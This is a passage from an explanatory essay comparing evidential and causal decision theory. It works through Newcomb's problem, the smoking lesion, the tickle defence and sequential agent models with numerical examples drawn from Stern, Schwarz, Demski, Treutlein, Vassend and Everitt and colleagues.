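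In some languages, editing the agent's procedure would also change some copies of it. The language Omega applies edits retroactively, so the edit would change a copy made by the line `model <- policy`, but not one that someone had typed in by hand. We could also replace every procedure whose text matches the agent's, but a predictor might have translated the code into another language, or proved what it returns without running it. Matching procedures by their output would replace too many. It would replace a broken machine that always prints "one", because its output matches that of `alwaysOne`, even though the machine would print "one" whatever the agent's procedure was.

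Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory treats the computation itself as what the agent chooses. He illustrates it with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, that are about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected every transistor and know that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, but you haven't worked out which. You give each answer a probability of 50%, yet you wouldn't pay anything to bet that the two screens will differ. A complete description of both machines doesn't remove this correlation, so a graph of their physical states can't represent it. Yudkowsky adds a variable for the output of the abstract calculation, with arrows to both screens. His agent represents its own decision in the same way, as the output of a computation that the predictor may also be running, so the variable also covers copies of the agent that have different names. This agent takes one box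 and chews the gum. To draw the arrows, though, someone still has to judge what else in the world is running the same computation.

That judgement is harder when the copies aren't exact. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Computer Scientists* asks whether a person considering not voting should imagine only her own vote changing, or the votes of everyone "sufficiently similar". A program's text doesn't specify how similar those people must be to her.

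### An intervention written as conditioning

Conditioning can also do the work of an intervention, if we make the program larger. Take the first Newcomb program, in which the contents of the box influence the action, and add a switch that records whether something outside set the action:

```
switch <- "off" with probability 0.9,
          "one" or "two" with probability 0.05 each
box    <- "full" with probability 0.5, otherwise "empty"

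if switch = "off":
    action <- "one" with probability 0.99 if box = "full", 0.01 if "empty";
              otherwise "two"
else:
    action <- switch

return payoff(box, action)
```

The line for the switch doesn't depend on the box, so learning that the switch is at "one" provides no evidence about the contents. Conditioning on the switch therefore gives the causal values without anyone editing a line:

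| What we condition on | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The action, with the switch off | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| The switch being set to that action | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| The action alone | 941,000 | 60,000 |

The last row is for an agent that can't tell whether something outside it set its action. The agent would prefer to take both boxes only if it were at least about 99.9% sure that something had.

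We can add a switch for the definition of `policy()` in the same way, and conditioning on that switch gives the values for program substitution. Ordinary conditional probability can reproduce all three columns of the earlier table, so a causal theorist needs no more mathematics than an evidential theorist. But the agent can't determine from the probabilities whether deciding amounts to setting the switch for its action, setting the switch for its procedure, or simply acting.

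Lattimore and Rohde (2019), in *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, use two linked copies of a model instead of a switch. Pearl had argued that probability theory can't express causal facts. Lattimore and Rohde answer with a construction in four steps:

1. Draw the causal graph for the system as people observed it.
2. Give each variable unknown parameters, such as the recovery rate for each treatment in each group of patients.
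3. Draw the graph again as it would be after the intervention, with the treatment set and its incoming arrows removed.
4. Make the two copies share all their parameters except those for how patients came to get the treatment.

The data from the first copy then update the shared parameters by Bayes' rule, and the second copy predicts the effect of the intervention. Sharing the parameters expresses the assumption that the intervention changes nothing else.

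Bayes' rule can't supply that assumption. Lattimore and Rohde give a table of 850 cases with two treatments, an outcome and a third variable. If the third variable influences which treatment people get, as the severity of an illness might, the success rates under intervention are 64% for treatment 1 and 44% for treatment 0. If the treatment influences the third variable instead, as it might with blood pressure, the rates are 54% for treatment 1 and 56% for treatment 0. So with the same data, treatment 1 is better under the first assumption and treatment 0 is better under the second. In both cases, the Bayesian calculation with uniform priors agrees with the do-calculus (Pearl's rules for working out the effects of interventions) to within one percentage point.

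The two methods behave differently when the data can't determine the effect. Román's `intervene` raised an exception when the smoking survey had no column for tar. A Bayesian calculation would still return a number, but Lattimore and Rohde show that the number would depend on the prior no matter how much data was collected.

In *Intervening is Conditioning*, Huber reaches a similar result without a second copy. Huber conditions on the action and its direct causes, then averages over the possible values of those causes using their original probabilities. In the one-step model, the hidden state is the action's only direct cause, so this gives the causal formula from the first section. Huber concludes that at least one version of CDT is a species of EDT, for an agent that takes into account all its evidence, including the fact that it *made* the action happen. This conclusion seems too quick,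 because an evidential theorist, who weights the hidden states by P(s | a), still needs a reason to accept that making the action happen calls for weighting them by P(s) instead.

### Is deciding an intervention?

Glymour and Meek proposed such a reason in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994). They argued that both camps maximise expected utility conditional on what one does, but that evidential theorists condition on the action itself, while causal theorists condition on an intervention that brings it about. Stern, in *Decision and Intervention*, quotes them as calling this "a substantive difference about the causal processes at work" in a decision. If they are right, one-boxers and two-boxers are reading different rows of the switch table because they disagree about what happens when someone decides.

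The proposal relies on the causal Markov condition, a standard assumption about causal graphs. It implies that two variables can be correlated only if one causes the other, they share a cause, or we have conditioned on something they both affect. An intervention comes from outside the graph and influences only the action and its effects, so the intervention should be independent of the box's contents.

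Wolfgang Schwarz made three objections to this in a blog post, *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*. First, there may be no switch. Suppose the agent's disposition fully determines its choice, and the predictor errs only because it sees imperfect signs of that disposition. Nothing outside the disposition could then set the action, yet the agent still has a decision to make. A robot with deterministic code is in this position, and many people study decision theory because they want to program such robots.

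Alternatively, something other than the agent's decision might change the action. For example, random electrical fluctuations in the agent's muscles might sometimes make it take one box. These fluctuations are interventions in the technical sense because they are independent of the prediction, but the value of one-boxing because of a twitch doesn't show what the agent should decide.

Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, responds to the problem of the missing switch on behalf of the interventionist. In Newcomb's problem, the agent should be confident that it is *not* intervening, because it has no reason to think itself an exception to the predictor's record. But a choice is genuine only if the other factors in the problem don't cause it, and norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. The agent should therefore consider only the cases in which it is intervening, however improbable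 they are. This also excludes twitches, which aren't decisions. The drawback is that the advice applies to a situation the agent is almost certain it isn't in. The agent must still give the switch some chance of being on, because otherwise conditioning on it would be undefined. Stern notes that Glymour and Meek's version treats interventions as hypothetical, with probability zero, and so departs from EDT.

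Schwarz credits his third objection to Stern. It concerns an agent that is unsure of the objective chances:

```
chance  <- 0.9 or 0.1, with probability 1/2 each
switch  <- on with probability chance
outcome <- good with probability chance
```

The agent knows that the switch and the outcome are causally unconnected, and `chance` is only a number it doesn't know. But if the switch is on, the chance is probably 0.9, so the probability of a good outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. If the switch is off, it falls to 0.18. An agent that conditions on its own intervention would therefore pay to intervene, although intervening doesn't affect the outcome. Editing the program to replace the line for the switch leaves the probability at 0.5. Conditioning on a switch is equivalent to an edit only if the switch's position gives no evidence about anything else, and the causal Markov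 condition doesn't guarantee this for an agent's beliefs.

Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, revised the theory by building on Lewis's version of CDT. For each causal hypothesis K, which includes the chances, the agent works out the expected utility of intervening. It then averages the results using the credence (its degree of belief) in each hypothesis before it acts:

EU(a) = Σ_K Cr(K) Σₒ Cr(o | do(a), K) u(o)

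In the example, a good outcome now has probability 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.5 whether or not the agent intervenes.

Schwarz at first thought this made interventions redundant. If "the box is full" and "the box is empty" are separate hypotheses, two-boxing yields $1,000 more under each, even if the agent conditions on its ordinary action. Schwarz withdrew the suggestion in *IDT again*, after a conversation with Stern. If a hypothesis makes the box certain to be empty, the contents no longer vary with the prediction. The arrow between them is then idle, and standard causal models don't allow idle arrows. When the agent knows the predictor's accuracy, there is arguably just one causal hypothesis, and the correlation between action and prediction holds within it. Stern's formula then requires the decision itself to be an intervention. Schwarz doubts that it can be, because the agent should expect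 the predictor to have foreseen whatever it decides. If it can't, even the revised theory recommends acting on a mere correlation.

Stern's later defence returns to Glymour and Meek's original rule and restricts the chances of choices instead. The switch was evidence about the outcome only because the two hypotheses gave it different chances. If both gave it a chance of 0.5, learning its position would not favour either hypothesis, and the probability of a good outcome would stay at 0.5. Stern proves more generally that if two events are independent under every hypothesis, and one of them has the same chance under every hypothesis, the events are also independent in the agent's overall beliefs. He considers two conditions on genuine choice that would ensure each option has the same chance under every hypothesis. Under "chance transparency", the agent is certain of the chance that it will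 choose each option. Under "chance indifference", all the options have equal chances.

Only the second condition helps when the agent has foreknowledge. In Stern's birthweight problem, an oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Smoking can cause this, but so can a genetic condition that is much more dangerous for the baby. Suppose that she is equally likely to smoke or not, that the genetic condition has probability 0.1, and that either cause is enough. If she abstains, the baby certainly has the genetic condition. If she smokes, the probability stays at 0.1. Conditioning on her intervention therefore favours smoking, although smoking can't change the baby's genes.

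Chance transparency permits this, since she may know all the chances. Chance indifference doesn't, because the oracle's news raises the chance that she smokes from 0.5 to 0.5/0.55, or about 0.91, so she no longer has a genuine choice. For such cases, Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* proposes that the agent treat the foreseen fact as also set from outside. If we replace the line for the baby's weight with "underweight", the condition has probability 0.1 whatever she does, and she should abstain if she dislikes smoking.

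Chance indifference is a demanding view because people come to most decisions already inclined one way by their upbringing or character, and a predictor relies on those inclinations. Stern accepts that the view may be naive and probably false. If so, he thinks its failure could start a new argument against causal recommendations from within the interventionist approach.

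## Where the probability of one's own action comes from

Stern's chance indifference failed for people already inclined one way before they decide. The factor P(a | s) represents such inclinations. The earlier programs assumed that an infected agent pets the kitten with probability 0.8 and a healthy one with probability 0.2. CDT deletes this factor before comparing actions, so an error in it can't change CDT's choice in a one-step problem. EDT's argument against petting depends entirely on it. But while the agent is still deciding whether to pet, it isn't obvious what would make such a probability right or wrong.

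The agent could learn the probability of its action from its own past behaviour, as universal agents do. But an evidential agent that never pets kittens would learn that P(pet) is close to zero, which creates another problem.

### Actions with probability zero

If the agent is certain that it will leave the kitten alone, EDT has no value for petting, because P(infected | pet) is 0/0. Everitt and colleagues therefore require the environment model μ to be "action-positive". For every hidden state s, every history h and every action a,

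μ(a | s, h) > 0 whenever μ(h | s) > 0

Action-positivity is a stronger condition than a one-step decision requires. With a perfect predictor, P(one-box | empty) is zero, but P(one-box) is still 0.5, so conditioning on one-boxing doesn't divide by zero. The stronger condition matters when the agent can learn the hidden state, as when both boxes are transparent. It rules out perfect predictors, so the error rate in the paper's version of Newcomb's problem has to be above zero.

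The requirement conflicts with another of Everitt and colleagues' assumptions, that the agent's policy is deterministic, because the policy fixes what the agent will do and the model must leave it open. They admit that "model and reality will disagree" here. They explain that the environment contains the agent and might modify its algorithm, so the agent may not act as it planned. They then assume that the model is accurate in the ways that matter to the agent, because they want to study planning problems rather than poor modelling.

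That assumption is hard to accept in the kitten problem. An evidential agent leaves the kitten alone whether or not the agent is infected, so 0.8 poorly describes what it does when infected. But the agent leaves the kitten alone because it uses 0.8 in its calculation.

### Beliefs that the agent never tests

Some theories of probability allow P(e | a) to have a value even when P(a) is zero. The agent then has beliefs about the outcome of every action, but experience may never correct the false ones. Suppose that every day an agent chooses between a left box with $5 in it and a right box with $10. It believes that the right box is empty, so it takes the left one, as it predicted it would, and gets the $5 it expected. The agent would keep making this bad choice if it expected any amount below $5 from the right box.

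Demski (2018), in *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)*, points out that one can't construct a Dutch book (a set of bets that guarantees a loss) from beliefs that are all conditional on something that never happens, because the bets never come into force. For the same reason, CDT and EDT may agree about the actions they keep taking and still settle on different ones. His example is XOR Blackmail. An honest and accurate predictor sends a demand for money only if either a disaster has struck the agent's house or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. EDT pays, because anyone who gets the letter and pays has an intact house. CDT refuses, because paying can't undo a disaster. Each agent can be right about what follows its own action, and they can keep disagreeing because neither tests the action it rejects. (Demski describes both as expecting no disaster,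 but an agent that refuses gets the letter only if there has been one.)

A standard fix is exploration, where the agent sometimes acts at random. If it tosses a coin to choose a box in one round out of 100, it will open the right box about five times in 1,000 rounds, find $10 each time and learn to prefer it. After that, exploring costs an average of 2.5 cents a round.

Exploration can also change the problem, because a random choice has different causes from a deliberate one. Newcomb's problem as usually stated doesn't mention coin tosses, so suppose the agent explores by tossing a coin, and the predictor knows the agent's policy perfectly but can't foresee the tosses. If the policy is to one-box, the opaque box is always full, and an exploratory two-boxing round pays $1,001,000. If the policy is to two-box, the opaque box is always empty, and an exploratory one-boxing round pays nothing.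 Two-boxing pays $1,000 more under either policy, so an evidential agent that knows its policy and learns from its exploration takes both boxes. If the predictor can also foresee the tosses, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000, so the agent takes one box.

Demski also considers ways to fill the gaps without making the agent explore. One is Jessica Taylor's COEDT, a version of EDT that gets its conditional beliefs from an idealised device called a conditional oracle. Another, which resembles trembling-hand equilibrium in game theory, treats an agent that never takes an action as the limit of agents that take it more and more rarely. This works for the two boxes, since the right box pays $10 however rarely the agent opens it. He notes that we would still need a reason to require a causal agent to be such a limit.

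A further difficulty is that EDT's choice in the kitten problem can depend on the ratio of two probabilities that are both close to zero. Suppose the agent's policy is to leave the kitten alone, but its hand slips and pets the kitten with probability 4δ if the agent is infected and δ if it is healthy. Then P(infected | pet) = 4δ/(4δ + δ) = 0.8, however small δ is. Petting is worth −7, and the value of leaving approaches −5 as δ shrinks, so EDT leaves the kitten alone. If the two slip rates are equal, P(infected | pet) is 0.5 and petting is worth −4, so EDT pets the kitten.

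### The tickle defence as a program

The tickle defence assumes that the agent can feel the urge that inclines it to act. Huttegger, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, credits it to Jeffrey and Eells, who argued that EDT can meet causal concerns within deliberation. (He also mentions the name "metatickle", which philosophers use when the agent observes its own beliefs and desires instead of a bodily urge.)

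To write the defence as a program, we can split the parasite's influence into two steps:

```
infected <- true with probability 0.5
desire   <- true with probability 0.875 if infected, 0.125 if not
action   <- "pet" with probability 0.9 if desire, 0.1 if not;
            otherwise "leave"
```

keep this run only if desire = what the agent feels
keep this run only if action = "pet"     [second version: "leave"]
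return utility(infected, action)
```

The new numbers preserve the old ones. An infected agent pets with probability 0.875 · 0.9 + 0.125 · 0.1 = 0.8, and a healthy one with probability 0.2. Without the first "keep" line, we get the original problem. With it, EDT pets the kitten:

| What the agent feels | P(infected), given pet | P(infected), given leave | Value of petting | Value of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
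| Not observed | 0.8 | 0.2 | −7 | **−2** |
| A desire to pet | 0.875 | 0.875 | **−7.75** | −8.75 |
| No desire to pet | 0.125 | 0.125 | **−0.25** | −1.25 |

The line for `action` uses `desire` but not `infected`, so once the desire is fixed, petting is better by 1. The reversal is another case of Simpson's paradox.

*Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend, 2022) describes the general strategy, in which a "sophisticated" evidential theorist imitates CDT by conditioning on whatever confounds the correlation between act and outcome. The tickle lies on the path from the gene to smoking, so conditioning on it has the same effect as conditioning on the gene.

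Critics reply that people may not know their own motives, and in the program a little uncertainty about the agent's desire is enough to stop EDT from petting the kitten. Suppose the agent's impression of its desire is right 90% of the time, and the impression is that it wants to pet. Its probability of infection is 0.87 if it pets the kitten but only 0.5 if it leaves, because leaving suggests that the impression was wrong, so EDT leaves. With these utilities, EDT pets only if the impression is right at least about 98.3% of the time.

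Whether the defence carries over to Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor tracks. Suppose the agent feels inclined to take one box, and agents follow their inclinations 90% of the time. One predictor reads the inclination with 99% accuracy. Another predicts the final choice with 99% accuracy, whether or not the agent follows the inclination.

| Given an inclination to one-box | One box | Two boxes |
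|---|---|---|
| Predictor reads the inclination | 990,000 | **991,000** |
| Predictor foresees the choice | **990,000** | 11,000 |

In the top row, the inclination serves as the tickle, and EDT takes both boxes. The predictor is still right about the final choice 89% of the time. In the bottom row, the choice provides evidence that the inclination doesn't, so EDT takes one box. Introspecting before deciding can't remove a correlation with the decision itself.

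### Can everyone in the population follow EDT?

The figures of 0.8 and 0.2 look like statistics about a population that presumably includes the agent. If everyone in the population follows EDT, nobody chooses to pet, infected or not, so the correlation they based that choice on should not exist. Demski raises this objection to the smoking lesion problem in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* and also tries to repair the problem.

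In *tobytrem's shortform*, a discussion thread on LessWrong, one contributor extends the objection from EDT to causal agents, who always smoke. If everyone follows CDT, the statistics can't be as stated. If only this agent does, the statistics describe other people, and the agent would be wrong to apply them to itself. On this view, one can't test an arbitrary decision procedure on the problem, because the lesion has to be able to influence that procedure.

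The slips described earlier restore a correlation. If infected evidential agents pet the kitten by accident 0.8% of the time and healthy ones 0.2%, petting is worth −7, leaving is worth about −4.99, and everyone's policy of leaving is consistent with the statistics. But the evidence about petting comes entirely from accidents, and it is unclear why it should apply to an agent that pets on purpose. A comment on *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* raises a related worry: if the lesion affects reasoning, the agent may be unable to carry out some of the strategies it is asked to choose between.

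Demski's repair gives the agents different desires and hides those desires from them. A factory makes equal numbers of two kinds of robot. Smoke-lovers gain 10 from smoking, and the others lose 1. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and every robot assigns destruction a utility of −100. Each robot's decision module evaluates actions with its utility function, and a separate epistemic module estimates probabilities without access to that function. The epistemic module has no access to the decision module's calculation either, which blocks the tickle defence. All the robots follow EDT and explore at some small rate.

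The others never want to smoke, so they smoke only when exploring. How a smoke-lover evaluates smoking depends on how often smoke-lovers in general smoke:

| How often smoke-lovers smoke | P(smoke-lover), given smoking | Value of smoking | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the exploration rate | 0.5 | −40 | −50 |
| At 1.5 times that rate | 0.6 | −50 | −50 |
| Almost always | about 1 | about −90 | about 0 |

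Smoke-lovers would start to smoke in the top row, where smoking is not evidence of anything, and stop in the bottom row, where it reveals that they are smoke-lovers. The population is stable only in the middle row, where smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5% of the time if the exploration rate is 1%. A correlation between a hidden trait and an action can therefore exist among agents who all follow EDT, but their choices determine its strength.

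A commenter worked out the equilibrium for other populations and checked it with a simulation. If a fraction n of the robots are smoke-lovers and n is below 0.9, the smoke-lovers smoke at 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²) times the exploration rate. When n is above 0.9, they smoke with probability 10 − 9/n, which is about 53% for n = 0.95.

Refusing to smoke doesn't save any smoke-lover, so these robots give up 10 for nothing. CDT keeps P(smoke-lover) at 0.5 for both actions, so a causal smoke-lover smokes. Demski adds that letting an evidential robot choose its policy in advance wouldn't help, because it has no earlier, more ignorant position to choose from. He suggests a rationale for CDT on this basis. An ideal agent could condition on every input to its own decision, and then the two theories would agree. An agent that can't do this makes errors if it follows EDT, and CDT corrects them by cutting the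 links that those inputs would have screened off.

Johannes Treutlein replied with payoffs under which the same ignorance makes CDT do worse. In his version, the robots don't mind being destroyed. Smoking is worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter will destroy, −90 to a smoke-lover that will survive, and −100 to any other robot. Refusing is worth 0. Only smoke-lovers have a reason to smoke, so an evidential smoke-lover treats smoking as proof that it is one, expects to be destroyed, and values smoking at 10. A causal smoke-lover calculates 0.5 · 10 + 0.5 · (−90) = −40 and refuses. The hunter will in fact destroy every smoke-lover, so the causal smoke-lover misses a certain gain of 10.

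Treutlein blames the way the robots calculate. A smoke-lover gives some probability to not being one, yet applies a smoke-lover's utilities to that possibility too. He proposes that the robot use each type's own utility function in the case where it is that type:

E[U | a] = P(lover | a) · E[U | lover, a] + P(other | a) · E[U | other, a]

Both types then do the same calculation, so a robot's action is no evidence of its type, and the two theories agree. But the robots can no longer act on their own tastes. In Demski's problem, smoking gains 0.5 · 10 − 0.5 · 1 = 4.5 on average, so all the robots smoke, including the ones that dislike it.

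Another commenter defended the causal verdict with a story that has the same payoffs. A magic sword helps good people do heroic deeds and gives evil people a lifelong itch, and nobody knows which kind they are. If you might well be evil, it seems sensible not to pick it up. Someone who felt a warm glow at the thought of heroism could infer that she was good, but she would be using information that she isn't supposed to have in this problem. This seems right about the sword, and it suggests that the robots are such a strange case because their decisions depend on a fact that they can't use in forming their beliefs.

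Demski responded to Treutlein with a rule that would combine the two theories. Condition on each action, then ask how much better it is than the other action would have been with the hidden facts unchanged:

Gain(a) = E[U | a] − E[U | a, do(the other action)]

In Demski's original problem, a smoke-lover's gain is 10 for smoking and −10 for refusing, so it smokes. In Treutlein's version, the rule recommends refusing, although Demski thought that the gains would be 10 and 0 and that the rule would again recommend smoking. If y is the probability of being a smoke-lover given refusal, the gain from refusing is 0 − (10y − 90(1 − y)) = 90 − 100y. Refusing is never evidence of being a smoke-lover, so y is at most 0.5 and the gain is at least 40.

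Jeffrey's ratifiability criterion is similar. An option is ratifiable if it still looks best in a causal comparison after the agent conditions on having decided on it. In Demski's version of the problem, smoking is the only ratifiable option for a smoke-lover. In Treutlein's version, both options are ratifiable, so where an agent starts can determine which one it settles on. A robot that has decided to smoke knows that it is a smoke-lover and still prefers to smoke, while one that has decided to refuse still thinks smoking is too risky.

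### When the best act is to change nothing

Vassend's own argument against EDT uses a computer that works most of the time but sometimes freezes, rather than a predictor or a lesion. The computer's owner knows nothing about computers and there is no repair shop nearby, so she should leave it alone. Vassend breaks her reasoning into two claims: leaving the computer alone won't affect the probability that it works, and tampering will lower that probability. He argues that EDT can't accept both.

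He doesn't assume that acts have probabilities, but the conflict is easiest to see if they do. Suppose that the computer works with probability 0.9 if she leaves it alone and 0.5 if she tampers, and that she gives herself a 20% chance of tampering. Her overall probability that it works is

0.8 · 0.9 + 0.2 · 0.5 = 0.82

Leaving the computer alone raises the probability that it works from 0.82 to 0.9, so in the evidential sense leaving it alone makes a difference. The overall probability is always an average over her possible acts, so if the probability given every other act is below that average, the probability given this one must be above it. Conditioning on confounders doesn't help, because the same averaging applies whatever else she holds fixed. The two figures would be equal if she were certain to leave the computer alone, but then the probability that it works given that she tampers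 would be 0/0.

CDT can accept both claims because it can treat doing nothing as leaving the program unedited. In Vassend's formal example, a machine has a hidden part U with two equally likely positions and a second part X that usually matches it. The machine works when they match. If they match 90% of the time, the unedited program gives a 0.9 probability that the machine works. Setting X by hand to either position breaks its link with U and lowers that probability to 0.5.

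EDT still recommends leaving the computer alone, since 0.9 is more than 0.5. Vassend objects that EDT can't reproduce the reasoning, which matters when the owner has no precise probabilities and only the two claims to go on. He anticipates the reply that EDT only covers how to use conditional probabilities, not how to arrive at them. He answers that EDT and CDT would not differ if proponents of both could justify their probabilities however they liked.

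An evidential theorist could reason instead from the claim that the computer is less likely to work if she tampers with it than if she doesn't. This claim also requires no precise numbers, and it is enough to settle what she should do. But under EDT, her baseline probability that the computer works can't leave out her own chance of tampering with it.

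## Evidential and causal choice over many steps

So far, each agent has made only one choice that mattered. An agent that keeps acting also has a record of its past actions. If infected agents are more likely to pet kittens, an agent that petted one yesterday has reason to think it is infected. A causal theorist can accept this, because yesterday's petting is now a fact the agent knows. Everitt and colleagues extended both theories to such agents and concluded that EDT has two natural extensions and CDT only one, though the claim about CDT is doubtful.

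### A loop of actions and percepts

In their model, the environment draws a hidden state once, and then the agent and the environment take turns:

```
state   <- drawn from the prior over hidden states
history <- empty

repeat m times:
    action  <- drawn with probabilities that depend on state and history
    percept <- drawn with probabilities that depend on state, history and action
    add action and percept to history

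return the sum of the utilities of the percepts
```

Write hᵢ for the history before step i. The agent's environment model μ then gives each complete run the probability

μ(s, a₁e₁ … aₘeₘ) = μ(s) · Πᵢ μ(aᵢ | s, hᵢ) · μ(eᵢ | s, hᵢaᵢ)

This is the one-step model with its last two factors repeated. The hidden state and all earlier actions and percepts can influence each new action and percept, but later events can't influence earlier ones. The factor μ(aᵢ | s, hᵢ) is again the agent's estimate of its own behaviour, and it must be above zero for every action. In the notebook that accompanies the theory, Leike and Everitt suggest reading this factor as partial information about the agent, or as other agents' beliefs about it.

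The number m is the agent's lifetime. The agent wants the highest total utility from its first m percepts and doesn't care what happens afterwards. Fixing m in advance keeps the total finite and avoids a kind of time inconsistency. Suppose a tree's crop is worth 1 on the first day and gains 1 every day, and the agent can pick it only once. An agent that always looks one day ahead plans on day 1 to pick the crop on day 2. On day 2, it can also see day 3, so it decides to wait. It does the same every day after that and never picks the crop. An agent with a fixed lifetime of ten days plans from the start to pick the crop on day 10 and follows that plan.

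A plan has to cover whatever might happen, so the agent chooses a policy π, which gives an action for every history. The value of taking action a after history h, and following π from then on, is

V(h, a) = Σₑ F(e) · [u(e) + V(hae, a′)], where a′ = π(hae)

F(e) is the agent's forecast that the next percept will be e, and V is zero once the lifetime is over. Everitt and colleagues call a policy optimal and time consistent if, after every possible history, it prescribes an action with the highest V. The agent can find such a policy by starting from the last step, where there are no later choices to consider, and working backwards. This rules out plans that look good at first but that the agent would abandon halfway.

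### Three forecasts of the next percept

The theories differ only in F. Sequential action-evidential decision theory (SAEDT) conditions on the next action:

F(e) = μ(e | h, a)

Sequential policy-evidential decision theory (SPEDT) also conditions on the agent's later actions being the ones that π prescribes:

F(e) = μ(e | h, a, π)

Sequential causal decision theory (SCDT) intervenes on the next action:

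F(e) = μ(e | h, do(a))

In the loop, an SAEDT agent keeps the runs in which its next action is a. Of those runs, an SPEDT agent keeps only the ones in which every later action follows the policy. An SCDT agent replaces the draw of its next action with a, so it discards no runs because of that action. SAEDT and SPEDT agree at the last step because there are no later actions to condition on.

To see what each agent learns from its own choices, suppose the agent finds out at step 1 whether it has a fever, and the kitten arrives at step 2. The agent's first action has no effect and is equally likely whether the agent is infected or healthy. Infected agents have a fever with probability 0.6 and healthy ones with probability 0.1. The other probabilities are the same as in the one-step problem, where half the agents are infected. An evidential agent plans to leave the kitten alone whether or not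 the agent has a fever.

Before step 1, an SAEDT agent assigns a fever a probability of 0.5 · 0.6 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.35, since its next action provides no evidence about infection. An SPEDT agent conditions on leaving the kitten alone later, even though it has not yet met the kitten. This lowers its probability of infection to 0.2 and its probability of a fever to 0.2 · 0.6 + 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.2. Everitt and colleagues describe the two kinds of evidence as "what I do next" and "the kind of agent I am".

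An SCDT agent's forecast is also 0.35. It would still be 0.35 if the agent intervened on its whole policy instead of its next action, as Everitt and colleagues prove in their Proposition 7:

μ(e | h, do(π)) = μ(e | h, do(π(h)))

Intervening on the whole policy deletes the factor for every remaining action, leaving a product of percept probabilities. The probabilities of the later percepts sum to one, so they drop out of the forecast for the next percept. Intervening on a future action cuts the arrows into it, so the action provides no information about the present. Everitt and colleagues infer from this result that CDT has no counterpart to the split between SAEDT and SPEDT.

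### What depends on the hidden state

Their Proposition 10 rewrites the forecasts as averages over the hidden state. For SAEDT and SCDT, it gives

μ(e | h, a) = Σₛ μ(s | h, a) · μ(e | s, h, a)

μ(e | h, do(a)) = Σₛ μ(s | h) · μ(e | s, h, a)

As in the one-step model, the two theories differ only in how they weight the hidden states. If only one hidden state is possible, it has all the weight in both formulas, so the theories coincide.

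SPEDT doesn't fit this pattern so neatly, because its forecast conditions on the later policy even once the hidden state is fixed:

μ(e | h, π) = Σₛ μ(s | h, π) · μ(e | s, h, π)

It can therefore differ from the other two forecasts when nothing is hidden at all. Suppose that it rains with probability 0.5, and that the agent wants to carry an umbrella when it rains and leave it at home when it doesn't. According to its model of itself, it remembers the umbrella in the rain only 20% of the time and leaves it at home on a dry day 80% of the time. Conditioning on the policy of always getting this right gives rain a probability of

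(0.5 · 0.2) / (0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.8) = 0.2

Everitt and colleagues argue that an SPEDT agent could not make rain less likely by planning to do something very improbable if it rained. Their reason is that most such plans are not time consistent, since the improbable action is usually not the best one once it is raining. This stops the agent from choosing actions to change its forecast. But carrying an umbrella in the rain is the best action here, so time consistency requires it, and the agent still expects too little rain.

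A modeller can also make SCDT agree with SAEDT by moving uncertainty out of the hidden state. For any environment model, the modeller sums the probabilities over the hidden states and treats the result as a new model with a single hidden state. Each history has the same probability as before. In the new model of Newcomb's problem, the box is not already full or empty when the agent chooses. One-boxing yields $1,000,000 with probability 0.99, as if a lottery took place after the choice. SAEDT and SPEDT use only the probabilities of actions and percepts, so their values don't change. SCDT's values become the same as SAEDT's, so an SCDT agent now takes one box.

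Moving uncertainty in the other direction can be harmless. If a coin lands after the agent acts, the modeller can put the result in the hidden state from the beginning without changing SCDT's values, as long as the result is independent of the action. The placement matters only for facts that the action is evidence about. Everitt and colleagues leave it to the modeller to decide what belongs in the hidden state and what is random noise, and they describe the lack of a general principle for this as an open problem. An evidential agent doesn't need such a principle, but a causal agent's choice can depend entirely on where the modeller puts the uncertainty, even though no record of actions and percepts could show which model was right.

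### When an action becomes evidence

The weight μ(s | h) in SCDT's forecast depends on the whole history, including the agent's own earlier actions. The intervention deletes only the factor for the next action. Once the agent has taken that action, it becomes part of the history, and the next forecast conditions on it like any other event. The paper makes two statements about this that are hard to reconcile. It states that for all the agents in the model, "past actions constitute evidence about the hidden state", but the reason it gives for CDT having a single extension is that a causal agent "does not consider its own actions evidence at all".

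A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what follows from this. It uses the kitten problem with the payoff delayed by one step. The agent pets the kitten or leaves it, then receives a blank percept that is the same in every case and has no utility. It then takes another action, which has no effect, and receives its payoff.

Under do(pet), the blank percept is certain, so the value of petting is just the value of being at the history "pet, blank". The forecast there uses

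μ(infected | pet, blank) = (0.5 · 0.8) / (0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.2) = 0.8

Petting is therefore worth 1 − 0.8 · 10 = −7. After "leave, blank", the probability of infection is 0.2, so leaving is worth −2. These are the evidential values, and the SCDT agent leaves the kitten alone. The same delay changes its choice in Newcomb's problem:

| | SCDT, payoff at once | SCDT, payoff one step later | Every action an intervention, payoff one step later |
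|---|---|---|---|
| Pet | **−4** | −7 | **−4** |
| Leave | −5 | **−2** | −5 |
| One box | 500,000 | **990,000** | 500,000 |
| Two boxes | **501,000** | 11,000 | **501,000** |

An SCDT agent takes both boxes if it opens them on the spot, but only one if it has to carry them home before opening them. For this choice, inserting a blank percept has the same effect as erasing the hidden state.

The last column comes from a forecast that remembers which actions were interventions. Suppose that the agent makes its plan after history h. When it considers a later point in the plan, the two methods weight the hidden states as follows, where the products run over the steps in between:

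SCDT: μ(s | h) · Πᵢ μ(aᵢ | s, hᵢ) · μ(eᵢ | s, hᵢaᵢ)

Every action an intervention: μ(s | h) · Πᵢ μ(eᵢ | s, hᵢaᵢ)

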